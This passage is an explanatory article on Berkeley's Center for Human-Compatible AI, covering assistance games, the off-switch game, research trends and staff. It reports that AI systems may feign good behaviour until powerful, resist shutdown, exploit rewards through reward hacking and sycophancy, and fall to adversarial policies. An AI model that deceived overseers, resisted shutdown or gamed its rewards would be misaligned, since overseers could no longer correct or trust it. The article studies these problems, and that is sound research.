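# The Center for Human-Compatible AI after the rise of language models

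## What the Center for Human-Compatible AI set out to do

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, with affiliates at other universities. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used textbooks on artificial intelligence, founded it in 2016. He started from the problem that people can rarely write down completely and correctly what they want, and that a capable machine pursuing a badly written objective can do great harm. CHAI set out to build machines that learn what people want instead of pursuing a fixed objective, an approach called value learning. It became the main academic center for research on assistance games, a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person whose goals it does not know. Language models, which companies train differently, have since come to dominate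 AI, and what became of CHAI's program in the meantime can be interpreted in several ways.

### Founding and mission

Most of the launch money came from Open Philanthropy (2016), which recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a center led by Russell. Seven other professors were named as investigators and collaborators: the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Open Philanthropy's reasons had at least as much to do with building a field as with any particular theory. It expected a center at a major university to make it easier to learn about AI safety and build a career in it, and it hoped the work would become an established part of mainstream machine learning. It gave a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending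 at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

CHAI describes its own, much larger goal as acquiring the means to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". "Provably" refers to conditional theorems, which show that a machine leaves a person no worse off if the machine's starting beliefs and the person's behavior meet certain assumptions. "Reorient" refers to the whole discipline. In *Progress Report*, a review of the center's first four years, Russell (2020) wrote that the new approach had to become the normal one among AI researchers at large rather than stay within a small safety community. By that standard, steadily producing good papers would not count as success if the rest of the field did not change. CHAI therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective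 general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics.

### The standard model and the three principles

Russell wants to replace what he calls the standard model. In this model, which he describes in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, people define the objective and the machine finds actions that can be expected to achieve it. A route planner gets a cost function and a destination. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and learns by trial and error to maximize the total over time. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics follow the same pattern, so the approach Russell wants to replace extends well beyond AI.

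Russell's textbook gives a small example of how this goes wrong. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for each piece of dirt it cleans up, its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. His larger example is the software that selects posts on social media, which usually aims to maximize clicks. He argues that such software can get more clicks by changing its users to make them more predictable, as well as by serving them better. At the center's launch he was already using the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Khan (2016) reported the Midas example in the Los Angeles Times article *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, along with the proposed remedy of machines that learn people's values by watching what they do.

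Greater capability makes the problem worse. A stronger optimizer finds more ways to meet the stated objective without meeting the intended one, and is better at getting around people who try to step in. Russell told Kelsey Piper of Vox in 2019 that a system with a fixed objective has an incentive to feign good behavior until it is powerful enough to succeed despite interference.

*Human Compatible*, a book Russell published that year for a general audience, proposes three principles in place of the standard model. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as it can. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Human behavior is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

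The second principle, uncertainty about the objective, is the unusual one, but it changes a machine's behavior only if more evidence can arrive while the machine is running. A machine that is unsure which of several reward functions is correct, and can never find out more, may as well maximize their average. From the outside, it would look the same as a machine with a fixed objective. Russell therefore sees the flow of information about preferences from people to machines at run time as the main difference between the two models. He is also puzzled that AI researchers took so long to consider uncertainty about the objective. In the 1980s they stopped assuming certain knowledge of the state of the world and the effects of actions, but they mostly kept assuming certain knowledge of the objective.

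### From inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell proposed in 1998, was the most readily available tool. It infers a reward function from behavior, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm observes someone acting, assumes that the person is pursuing some reward optimally or nearly optimally, and searches for a reward function that would make the observed actions the best available. Usually many reward functions fit, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them or a prior distribution over them. A common variant allows for small mistakes by assuming that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value.

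*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave two reasons why a robot can't just watch people, learn their reward function and act on it. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers a desire for coffee should not want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective that the person gets what they want. The second problem is harder. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently and alone, as though no robot were there, but efficient action is often a poor way to teach. Someone who wanted the robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are, and the robot would do well to ask what an unfamiliar button is for. The IRL framework doesn't allow for such explanations or questions.

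So they recast the problem as a game for two players, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Assistance game is the later and more general name. It consists of:

- a set of world states, S;
- two sets of actions, one for the human (Aᴴ) and one for the machine (Aᴿ);
- a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
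- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, holds throughout the game, and which only the human observes;
- a single reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), whose value both players receive at every step;
- a starting distribution over states and parameters, known to both players, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that weights later rewards less.

The parameter θ can stand for anything that encodes the goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that for a programming task it could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass. Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Both policies can depend on past states and both players' past actions, but only the human's can depend on θ. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted sum of R.

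Because the person and the machine share a reward, both get more of it if the machine works out θ. This gives the machine an incentive to learn and the person an incentive to teach, so neither behavior has to be specified separately. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a later CHAI paper, traces the word "cooperative" to the person's incentive to teach.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot, acting alone, makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. If θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, a person acting in isolation would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that starts with every value of θ equally likely, and assumes the person is maximizing the value of those two items, concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of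 0.75. It therefore makes ninety paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this person. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1.00, the same robot concludes that the preference is even and makes fifty of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 at the start and gains 3.2 later. Acting optimally in isolation, which IRL assumes people do, is therefore not always a person's best choice, even when the robot expects it. The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task. An efficient demonstration taught the robot little beyond where the highest reward was, while one designed to teach also visited a second area of high reward and gave the robot a better overall estimate.

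Finding optimal policies for cooperative games in which each player has private information is among the harder problems in computer science, and the running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any such game reduces to a partially observable decision problem, in which a single agent sees only part of the true situation. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, and the machine can act optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ. They added that the reduced problem may still be very hard, and that their optimal pair of policies assumes the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from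 demonstrations, judged the formulation useful as a theoretical tool and a basis for practical methods, but said exact solutions are hard to find. It also cautioned that a person who teaches optimally has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and that simply doing the task well could be easier.

### The off-switch game

In arguing for safety, CHAI's researchers relied most on a result from a much smaller game. Russell had worried that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a built-in survival instinct, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* what would remove that reason.

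The robot moves first and has three options. It can take an action at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is the action's value to the human, which the robot does not know. Suppose that the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which and never errs.

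| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring has the highest expected value because the human blocks the action when it would be bad. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the expected value of deferring minus that of its next best option, here 6 − 2 = 4. For a human who never errs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The incentive equals the smaller of the robot's expected gain from the good case (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected loss it avoids in the bad case (0.4 × 10 = 4). Their result is an instance of a familiar theorem in decision theory,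 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it believes with probability 0.99 that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9, a difference of only 0.1, and at certainty the difference disappears. The result also depends on how closely the human's choice tracks the action's real value. If a coin toss replaces the human, deferring in the first example is worth only 1, half of what the robot gets by going ahead. Real people fall somewhere between a coin toss and perfect judgment, and the same paper shows that a sufficiently error-prone human can give the robot reason to bypass the switch. Four years later Russell called the result a partial solution. A machine with a badly chosen prior could wrongly conclude that it knew human preferences perfectly, and it could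 then resist shutdown.

### How companies train language models

While CHAI was developing this theory, companies developed another way to make machines helpful. They begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Post-training teaches it to do so, typically in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the network to imitate examples of the responses they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's responses by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and developers fit a reward function to those judgments and train the model further to produce responses that score highly. Laidlaw and colleagues called this sequence, with its variants,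 the dominant paradigm for training general AI assistants. Like value learning, it uses human judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people disagree about how similar the two approaches are.

### Four claims and three verdicts

It helps to take CHAI's agenda apart, because it contains four claims and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

The diagnosis is that fixed objectives are dangerous, and become more dangerous as machines become more capable. It could be correct even if nobody ever builds a useful assistance game.

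The framework claim is that assistance games are the right formal description of a machine that helps people. Russell reported in 2020 that CHAI had shown how to fit many settings from other safety groups into this framework. The framework is so general that hardly any experiment could contradict it. The practical risk is that nobody can compute its solutions, or that developers find they don't need it.

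Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers people's goals from their behavior. In Scientific American in 2016, Russell predicted that machines would learn enough about human values to pose no threat to humanity, partly by watching people and partly from the vast written and filmed record of people acting and others reacting. Open Philanthropy listed IRL from text and video among the new center's possible research topics. Every such inference relies on a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's actions depend on their goals. If that model is wrong, even good data can lead to wrong conclusions.

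The last claim, about deference, is that uncertainty about goals makes a machine accept correction. The off-switch theorem proves this for a single decision and a human who makes no errors. The claim does not depend on IRL, since the uncertainty could come from any source, but it does require that the human's choices carry information about what is good for them.

By the measure Russell set in 2020, the new model has clearly not displaced the standard one, though people disagree about why. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley team that includes Russell and Dragan, still described assistance games as "a poorly studied method" for training AI assistants.

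A claim can be refuted, absorbed or outcompeted, and each outcome leaves different evidence. A claim was refuted if someone showed it to be false or unworkable, by a proof, a counterexample or an experiment, so that more money and more researchers would not have rescued it. It was absorbed if its substance is now part of language-model training, perhaps under another name. It was outcompeted if it was neither refuted nor absorbed, but a rival approach produced useful systems sooner and drew away attention, talent and money.

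| Verdict | CHAI's papers | CHAI's people | Practice of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Negative results, after which researchers drop the claim or repair its assumptions | Researchers leave the topic and give its failure as the reason | Systems that ignore the claim do well exactly where it predicts trouble |
| Absorbed | Work that carries the idea over to language models and shows the correspondence | Graduates continue the same line of work inside companies | Training methods or products contain the idea, whatever companies call it |
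| Outcompeted | Few papers and small test environments, without a decisive negative result; good results when someone does scale up | Researchers switch to language models because the tools, funding and jobs are there | Companies adopt what is cheaper or ready sooner, without a serious trial of the alternative |

Some of the most visible evidence hardly distinguishes between these explanations. One would expect fewer assistance-game papers whether the framework had been refuted or outcompeted. Graduates taking jobs at AI companies fits absorption and competition equally well until one looks at what they work on there. The more telling evidence is the reasons researchers give for changing direction, whether a company's training method has the properties the theory requires or only resembles one that does, and what happens when someone tries assistance games at a serious scale.

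The verdicts also fit some of the four claims better than others. Frameworks and methods are tools, and a better or cheaper tool can replace them. The diagnosis is a statement about the world, and people may ignore it for years without making it less true. The off-switch theorem is mathematics and will stay valid, but experience can refute the assumption that real machines and real people resemble the players in the game.

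Russell thinks the field took the wrong approach. His view leads to much the same forecast about papers and careers as the view that value learning was outcompeted, but he also judges the winning approach to be unsafe. Whether he is right about that depends mostly on whether the diagnosis is correct and how well it applies to language models.

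## How the center's research changed from 2020 to 2026

Russell and his staff published progress reports on CHAI in September 2020, April 2022 and May 2023. OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 a few months before the first report and released ChatGPT six months before the third. The reports therefore show how CHAI described its work while language models grew from a research topic into a mass product. They also list the center's papers, which don't always match the descriptions.

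### Three progress reports

In 2020 Russell organized his account of CHAI's research around the "new model", his term for machines that follow his three principles. He presented the assistance game as one formal version of that model and wrote that CHAI was only in the first phase of making the model practical and safe. His main example of AI already out of control was social media, and he did not discuss language models.

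Russell expected most AI researchers to keep the standard model until someone showed that the new one could replace it in practice. He suggested that CHAI might show this, perhaps together with companies, in recommender systems (software that chooses what to show people online), personal digital assistants, personal robots, financial advisors and interactive design tools. Two years later, millions of people were using a digital assistant, ChatGPT, but OpenAI had trained it with SFT and RLHF.

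Russell also asked when a machine does better to learn people's preferences than to imitate their behavior. He saw a "gaping hole" in AI research, which had no solid theory of why a machine should know things, reason and plan when it could simply learn a rule that turns everything it has observed so far into its next action. Language models work roughly by such a rule, since they produce each piece of text from the text before it. CHAI had identified a question that language models would soon make urgent, and planned to answer it with theorems about abstract environments that have many possible states but simple rules.

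The April 2022 report is weaker evidence of CHAI's priorities than its date suggests, because Russell and his staff reused the opening pages of the 2020 report almost word for word. They still wrote of the center's "first four years", gave the same staff numbers, and referred readers to a section on future plans that the new report did not contain. The new material covered mid-2020 to the end of 2021, when CHAI researchers published 54 papers. Language models appear only in the list of those papers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, one of the papers listed, introduced a test of knowledge in many school and professional subjects that became a standard benchmark for language models.

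Near the top of the May 2023 report, Russell called ChatGPT's release a turning point that had set off a race among technology companies to build more capable language models. He then listed five research themes, starting with assistance games: the others were recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among multiple agents, and the social impacts of AI. Language models were not a separate theme. He also described assistance games much more loosely than before, as research on how AI systems can best learn from human instruction, especially imperfect instruction. That description leaves out the shared reward and the machine's uncertainty about it, and would fit much ordinary RLHF research.

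Russell responded to ChatGPT mainly through policy work. He saw an opportunity for CHAI to pay more attention to regulation, and between January and May 2023 he met officials at 10 Downing Street and the US State Department, as well as the staff of several US senators. In research, he used language models mostly to argue for provable safety, because no one designs them in the traditional sense or knows the principles by which they work.

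According to the 2023 report, student researchers produced 32 papers from May 2022 through April 2023. This doesn't show that output fell from the earlier 54, because those papers came from all CHAI researchers over 18 months. Neither figure covers January to April 2022.

### What the papers were about

The paper lists allow a rough check on these descriptions. One can sort the papers by title alone, counting journal, conference and workshop papers and preprints once per list, and leaving out books, chapters, theses, white papers, essays and opinion pieces. The rule below assigns each title to the first theme that fits:

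1. Language models: the title mentions language or language models.
2. Recommender systems: it mentions recommenders, online platforms or user engagement.
3. Assistance games and reward learning: it mentions assistance to people, human feedback, preferences, values or rewards.
4. Multi-agent work: it mentions games between agents, teams, collaboration, coordination or collective decisions.
5. Robustness: it mentions adversaries, robustness or misgeneralization.
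6. Other: everything else.

Some later papers come from CHAI's news pages, where the newest item is from March 2025. These pages carry selected announcements, so the last column counts only items that CHAI presented as research papers.

| Theme | 2022 report | 2023 report | News pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Recommender systems | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Assistance games and reward learning | 13 | 6 | 3 |
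| Multi-agent work | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Robustness | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 36 | 12 |

The share of papers on assistance games and reward learning fell from 30% in the 2022 report to 17% in the 2023 report. Few papers in either report are about language models, so the center had not switched to them by the spring of 2023. The release of ChatGPT also can't explain most of the fall, because researchers had already submitted many of the papers in the 2023 report to conferences by then.

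Assistance games in the strict sense nearly disappeared from the center's paper titles. Two papers in the 2022 report have the word "assistance" in their titles, *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* and *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. No paper in the 2023 report or on the news pages does, although Russell put assistance games first among his themes in 2023. Most of the remaining work under this heading was on reward learning, which studies how a machine can infer a reward function from human feedback and how the result can go wrong. Reward learning is as useful to people who do RLHF as it is to people who build assistance games.

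The rule misclassifies many papers. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* tested language models on moral judgments, but the rule puts it under reward learning because of its title. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* infers people's preferences from the state they left the world in, but the rule puts it under "other". *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* counts as assistance, although it is about teaching people.

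Five of the eight multi-agent papers in the 2023 report came from one affiliate, Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles. Without the affiliates' papers, 25 remain, of which 5 (20%) concern assistance games or reward learning and 3 concern multi-agent work. The apparent growth of multi-agent research then largely disappears, and the fall in reward learning becomes somewhat smaller. The totals also differ from Russell's. His total of 54 may include chapters, theses and articles. His count of 32 student papers matches no single group in the 2023 list, which has eleven titles under the graduate students' heading and puts other papers that students co-wrote under other headings.

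Few of the center's papers are about recommender systems, but these bear directly on Russell's diagnosis, since billions of people were already using recommenders with fixed objectives. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a 2022 conference paper, Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Anca Dragan addressed Russell's worry that such software changes its users. They proposed ways to estimate these changes and penalize the system for causing them, which repairs the objective without requiring the recommender to be uncertain about anything.

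Jonathan Stray, CHAI's senior scientist for recommender systems, also co-wrote a brief for a US Supreme Court case on whether platforms are liable for what they recommend. He and his co-authors argued that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm rather than on the type of algorithm it uses, since a rule about algorithms would discourage companies from developing better ones.

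### How central CIRL was

One objection to judging CHAI by its assistance-game papers is that they were only part of its work. On this view, outsiders mistook CHAI for a CIRL laboratory because CIRL was its best-known early result and the one Russell talked about most. The 2016 paper worked out one formal setting, and its findings about teaching were examples of what the formalism could do. CHAI's larger program was to rebuild AI for machines that keep receiving information about what people want, and it also had researchers working on quite different subjects. If so, a shortage of CIRL papers after 2020 would be weak evidence about the center's direction.

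The 2020 report supports the narrow part of this objection. Russell listed fourteen specific outputs from the Berkeley group, and CIRL was third, after his general-audience book and his textbook. Of the roughly 180 publications in the appendix, two have CIRL in their titles and six others mention inverse reinforcement learning. Many of the rest have no obvious connection to either. For example, Joseph Halpern wrote about causality, Michael Wellman about trading strategies, and Tom Griffiths about the psychology of human decisions.

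Value learning as a whole, however, was no sideline. Seven of the fourteen outputs belong to it:

- CIRL itself;
- the off-switch game and a related paper on obedience;
- inverse reward design, in which the robot treats a reward function that a person has written down as evidence about the true one, and is cautious in situations the person probably did not have in mind;
- assistance games with more realistic models of people, including the first experiments with human participants;
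- studies of what happens when the machine's human model is wrong;
- a theory that brings many methods of learning preferences under one framework;
- a method for inferring preferences from the state of the world, on the grounds that people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves.

Three more outputs were books, two by Russell and one by the writer Brian Christian, that promoted or recounted the move away from the standard model. The other four were a survey of research relevant to existential risk and work on negotiation between people who share an AI system, cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, and attacks on trained agents. Russell wrote that any theory of AI's effects on society would be ungrounded without CIRL as a conceptual building block, and he listed basic theory for assistance games first in his plans. In 2020, CHAI could fairly be called a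 value-learning laboratory.

Multi-agent and robustness research were already on the 2020 list, and Russell had announced that multi-agent risk would become a significant part of the agenda. Their presence in later lists therefore isn't evidence that researchers abandoned a failed theory or switched topics to follow language models. The fall in value-learning titles is a real change, because Russell gave value learning more room than any other part of the program.

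### Attacks on Go programs

CHAI's best-known robustness result concerns the board game Go. Computer programs had played Go far better than any human since the late 2010s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in such a program rather than to play well. The opponent found a simple way to win, which Russell called a silly strategy that no human would fall for.

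Gleave, Russell and others had reported a similar result in 2020 with simulated robots that compete in physical games. They trained opponents that made a capable robot fail even though the opponents seemed to behave at random. Standard tests had not revealed this weakness, because a system can do well against ordinary opponents and still play terribly in some situations. Russell saw both results as support for a view common at CHAI, that AI systems that look reliable may have serious hidden flaws. In 2023 he applied this view to every kind of deep learning system, including language models.

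The Go result is strong evidence for that view but does not bear on the diagnosis about objectives. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the program had the right objective but had learned to pursue it unreliably. A machine in an assistance game could fail in the same way if it used a neural network to infer what people want. In an unusual situation, it might be confident in a wrong conclusion when it should be uncertain, and uncertainty about goals would then fail to protect people.

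### Learning when to ask for help

Some of CHAI's later research deals with this problem. Tu Trinh, Ben Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Mohamad Danesh studied it in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). Goal misgeneralization happens when a machine learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. In a common example, a video-game character earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the character may learn to run to the right. When someone moves the coin, the character runs skillfully past it to the end of the level.

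This failure goes beyond the one Russell's diagnosis describes. The designer wrote down the correct objective, a reward for the coin, but the machine still acquired the wrong goal because the training levels did not favor one goal over the other. Trinh and colleagues studied whether an agent could avoid the harm by asking a mentor for help when uncertain. CHAI summarizes the answer as "mostly yes", but says current methods have substantial weaknesses.

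The off-switch game helps explain why this is hard. In the earlier example, consulting the human was worth 4 to a robot that was 60% sure of its action, but only 0.1 to one that was 99% sure. Those figures leave out the value of the human's time. If each consultation uses expert time worth 1, the first robot gains 3 by asking and the second loses 0.9. A character that has learned to run to the right may well resemble the second robot. It has reached the end of the level thousands of times, and nothing in its experience suggests that it has misunderstood the task. To ask at the right moment, it must detect that the situation is unfamiliar before it makes the mistake.

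The same four researchers generalized this problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025). In the general version, which they call learning to yield and request control, a machine must learn when to act on its own and when to ask an expert for help. It has to ask often enough to get the help it needs without wasting the expert's time. The researchers built an open-source benchmark with tasks from several domains, proposed a new way of validating strategies, and compared several learning methods on the benchmark. CHAI presents the results as guidance for later research and does not claim that any method solved the problem.

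Both papers keep much of the deference claim, in which an uncertain machine does well to leave the decision to a person who knows better, but they drop most of the assistance-game framework. The machine in CIRL is unsure what the person wants, whereas the machine in these papers is unsure whether it can cope with an unfamiliar situation. CHAI's staff profiles, *Our People*, similarly describe Plaut's research as the study of how models handle unfamiliar inputs, with the aim of finding methods that researchers can test on today's systems and perhaps scale to much more advanced ones.

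That change has a practical advantage, because nobody needs to list the possible human goals in advance. It also weakens the guarantee, because the off-switch theorem is about uncertainty over the reward. A machine that asks for help when its inputs look strange may not ask when it has the wrong goal in a situation that looks familiar.

### Penalizing sycophancy

Work on language models took CHAI's researchers further from assistance games. One example is research on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. RLHF can encourage sycophancy because people often rate agreeable answers highly. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Henry Papadatos, a visiting master's student, and Rachel Freedman, the CHAI doctoral student supervising him, tried to reduce it by correcting the reward.

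A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads a neural network's internal activity. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, here sycophancy, records the activity that each one produces, and finds a weighted sum of the activity that separates the two groups. The probe then gives any new answer a sycophancy score. In outline, the corrected reward is

corrected reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score,

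where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero the model goes on flattering people whenever flattery pays. A larger λ makes an honest answer score higher than a flattering one that raters like slightly better, though too large a value could punish a model for agreeing with users who are right. CHAI reports that the method reduced sycophancy and that researchers could apply it to other unwanted behavior that RLHF does not discourage enough.

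The paper supports Russell's diagnosis, since it starts from a learned reward that measures the wrong thing and a language model that exploits it. But its remedy stays within the standard model, because the researchers identify a fault, adjust the reward and have the language model maximize the new one. The language model never has to be unsure of its goal, and the method helps only with faults that somebody has noticed and can find examples of.

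### Preferences that change or conflict

The assistance game of 2016 has one human, whose reward parameter θ never changes. CHAI's researchers knew that neither assumption was realistic. In 2020 Russell called stable preferences "Version 0" of the new model, and warned that machines built on it might freely modify what people want. Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Russell and Dragan returned to the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which CHAI announced in 2024.

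The difficulty is partly conceptual. Suppose that an assistant can either help a person finish a novel or get the person interested in video games, which are easier to supply. The first is better by the person's present preferences, but the second may be better by the preferences the person would have afterwards. An instruction to satisfy the person's preferences doesn't specify which set counts, and even a machine that knew everything about both sets would still need a rule for choosing between them.

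Disagreement among people causes a similar problem. RLHF normally fits a single reward function to judgments from many people, as though the judgments were noisy reports from one person. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Freedman and colleagues, including the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

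In a classic example from that theory, three people rank the answers A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Developers who fit one reward function to such judgments settle the disagreement, usually without having chosen a rule for doing so. Voting theorists have long studied such rules and know a lot about the advantages and defects of each.

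This work drew on CHAI's earlier research. By 2020 the center had extended the economist John Harsanyi's theorem on combining individual preferences into a social one so that it covered people with different beliefs. In 2022 and 2023 Freedman wrote about learning from several teachers with different expertise, and she later gave a talk on choosing which teacher to ask during RLHF. Tianyi Qiu, a CHAI intern, connected social choice with learning theory in a 2024 workshop paper, *Representative Social Choice*.

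Social choice keeps the idea that a machine should not take its objective for granted, but learning more about people may not resolve the doubt. In an assistance game there is a true θ, and the machine can become more certain of it by watching and asking. When people disagree, there may be no single θ to find. Asking more questions would show more accurately how they disagree, but someone would still have to decide how much each person's view should count. The off-switch argument is also less clear, since the machine would need to know whose decision to switch it off represents the group.

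### The record after March 2025

CHAI's website has little information about the most recent period. In August 2026, the progress-report page still showed the May 2023 report. In December 2026, the news page looked much the same as in a copy that Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI organizations, had stored that March. The newest item on the news page was *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, dated March 7, 2025.

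CHAI's website is out of date, so gaps in it are poor evidence that research has stopped. In September 2026, CHAI still described the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's move to Princeton, due in July 2018, as a future event. CHAI was also active during the gap after the 2023 report. Its eighth annual workshop, in June 2024, drew over 200 participants, its highest attendance up to then. The news page does not mention *AssistanceZero*, the 2025 paper in which Laidlaw and colleagues returned to assistance games on a larger scale, although Russell and Dragan co-wrote it.

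The entry *Assistance games, assistive agents* in Shallow Review, an outside catalog of AI safety research, names Russell and Dragan among the people in the area and includes *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which Dragan co-wrote. In that work, as in *AvE*, the 2020 paper on assistance through empowerment, a machine helps people by increasing what they can do, without first working out their goals. This applies part of the assistance idea to language models without using inverse reinforcement learning. The Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, where Hadfield-Menell works, published *Open-Universe Assistance Games* in 2025, so by then researchers outside Berkeley were also working on the framework.

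The center's stated purpose changed much less than its papers did. In November 2026, CHAI still promised in *Our Research* to rebuild AI on "provably beneficial principles", on the grounds that nobody knows how to express being good for humanity as an optimization problem.

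## Staff, graduates and funding

While CHAI's papers moved away from assistance games, the center stayed roughly the same size. New students arrived about as fast as others left, many of those who left joined companies that build language models, and the largest donor kept giving. CHAI's records of staffing and funding are incomplete, and people change jobs for many reasons, so the numbers are weaker evidence of why the research changed than they seem.

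### Size since 2020

In September 2020 Russell counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, a staff of 5, and about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them doctoral students. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) repeats these figures, so a more recent count has to come from the people CHAI listed on its website in September 2026.

| Group | September 2020 | September 2026 |
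|---|---|---|
| Faculty investigators | 9 | 10 |
| Affiliates | 18 | 30 |
| Graduate students and research fellows | about 30 | at least 27 |
| Administrative staff | 5 | 3 |
| Other researchers | no separate figure | 6 |

The clearest increase is in affiliates, most of whom have their main job elsewhere. Russell reported eight new affiliates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 and four more in the year to spring 2023, enough to account for the whole rise. Ten graduate students joined over the same two periods. Russell also reported that ten people completed their doctorates, although one, Karthika Mohan, was finishing a postdoctoral post.

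The 2026 column's count of 27 students and fellows is probably too high. Six of the doctoral students on the list started in 2019 or 2020, so they would now be starting their seventh or eighth year, longer than most American doctorates in computer science take. Recent intake also looks small. CHAI lists at least six doctoral students who started in the three years from fall 2023, whereas a record six joined Russell and Dragan in fall 2020 alone. The core group may therefore have shrunk, but the list is too unevenly updated to confirm this. It includes a student who arrived in fall 2025, yet Hadfield-Menell's entry still describes the MIT job he started in July 2021 as upcoming.

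Seven of the eight professors who started the center are still on its faculty list. The eighth, Joseph Halpern, was listed in March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *CHAI Team*, but had been removed by September. The newest members appear to be Emma Pierson, who uses machine learning to study inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang, who works on human behavior and public health. Neither focuses on value learning.

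Interest in CHAI's wider subject grew much faster than the center did. About 30 people attended its annual workshop in 2017 and 150 in 2020. Slightly more than half of the 2020 attendees told CHAI that the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. By June 2023 attendance had passed 200. The program that year had eight subjects, including human value learning and the alignment of language models, although Russell had left language models out of the center's five research themes that spring.

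### Where the assistance-game researchers went

Eleven people wrote most of CHAI's papers on assistance games and the closely related problems of learning from human feedback, or led the recent ones. For each person, the table gives the latest position CHAI lists and the work it describes. The table also includes Dragan's role as head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which she took on in 2024, because CHAI's profile lists only her Berkeley professorship.

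| Researcher | Doctoral study | Latest post | Type | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT | University | Assistance games; uncertainty about objectives |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013–2018 | Assistant professor, Princeton | University | Robots that plan safely around people |
| Anca Dragan | Supervisor | Associate professor, Berkeley; Google DeepMind from 2024 | University and AI company | Human–robot interaction; AI safety |
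| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | AI company | Safety of artificial general intelligence |
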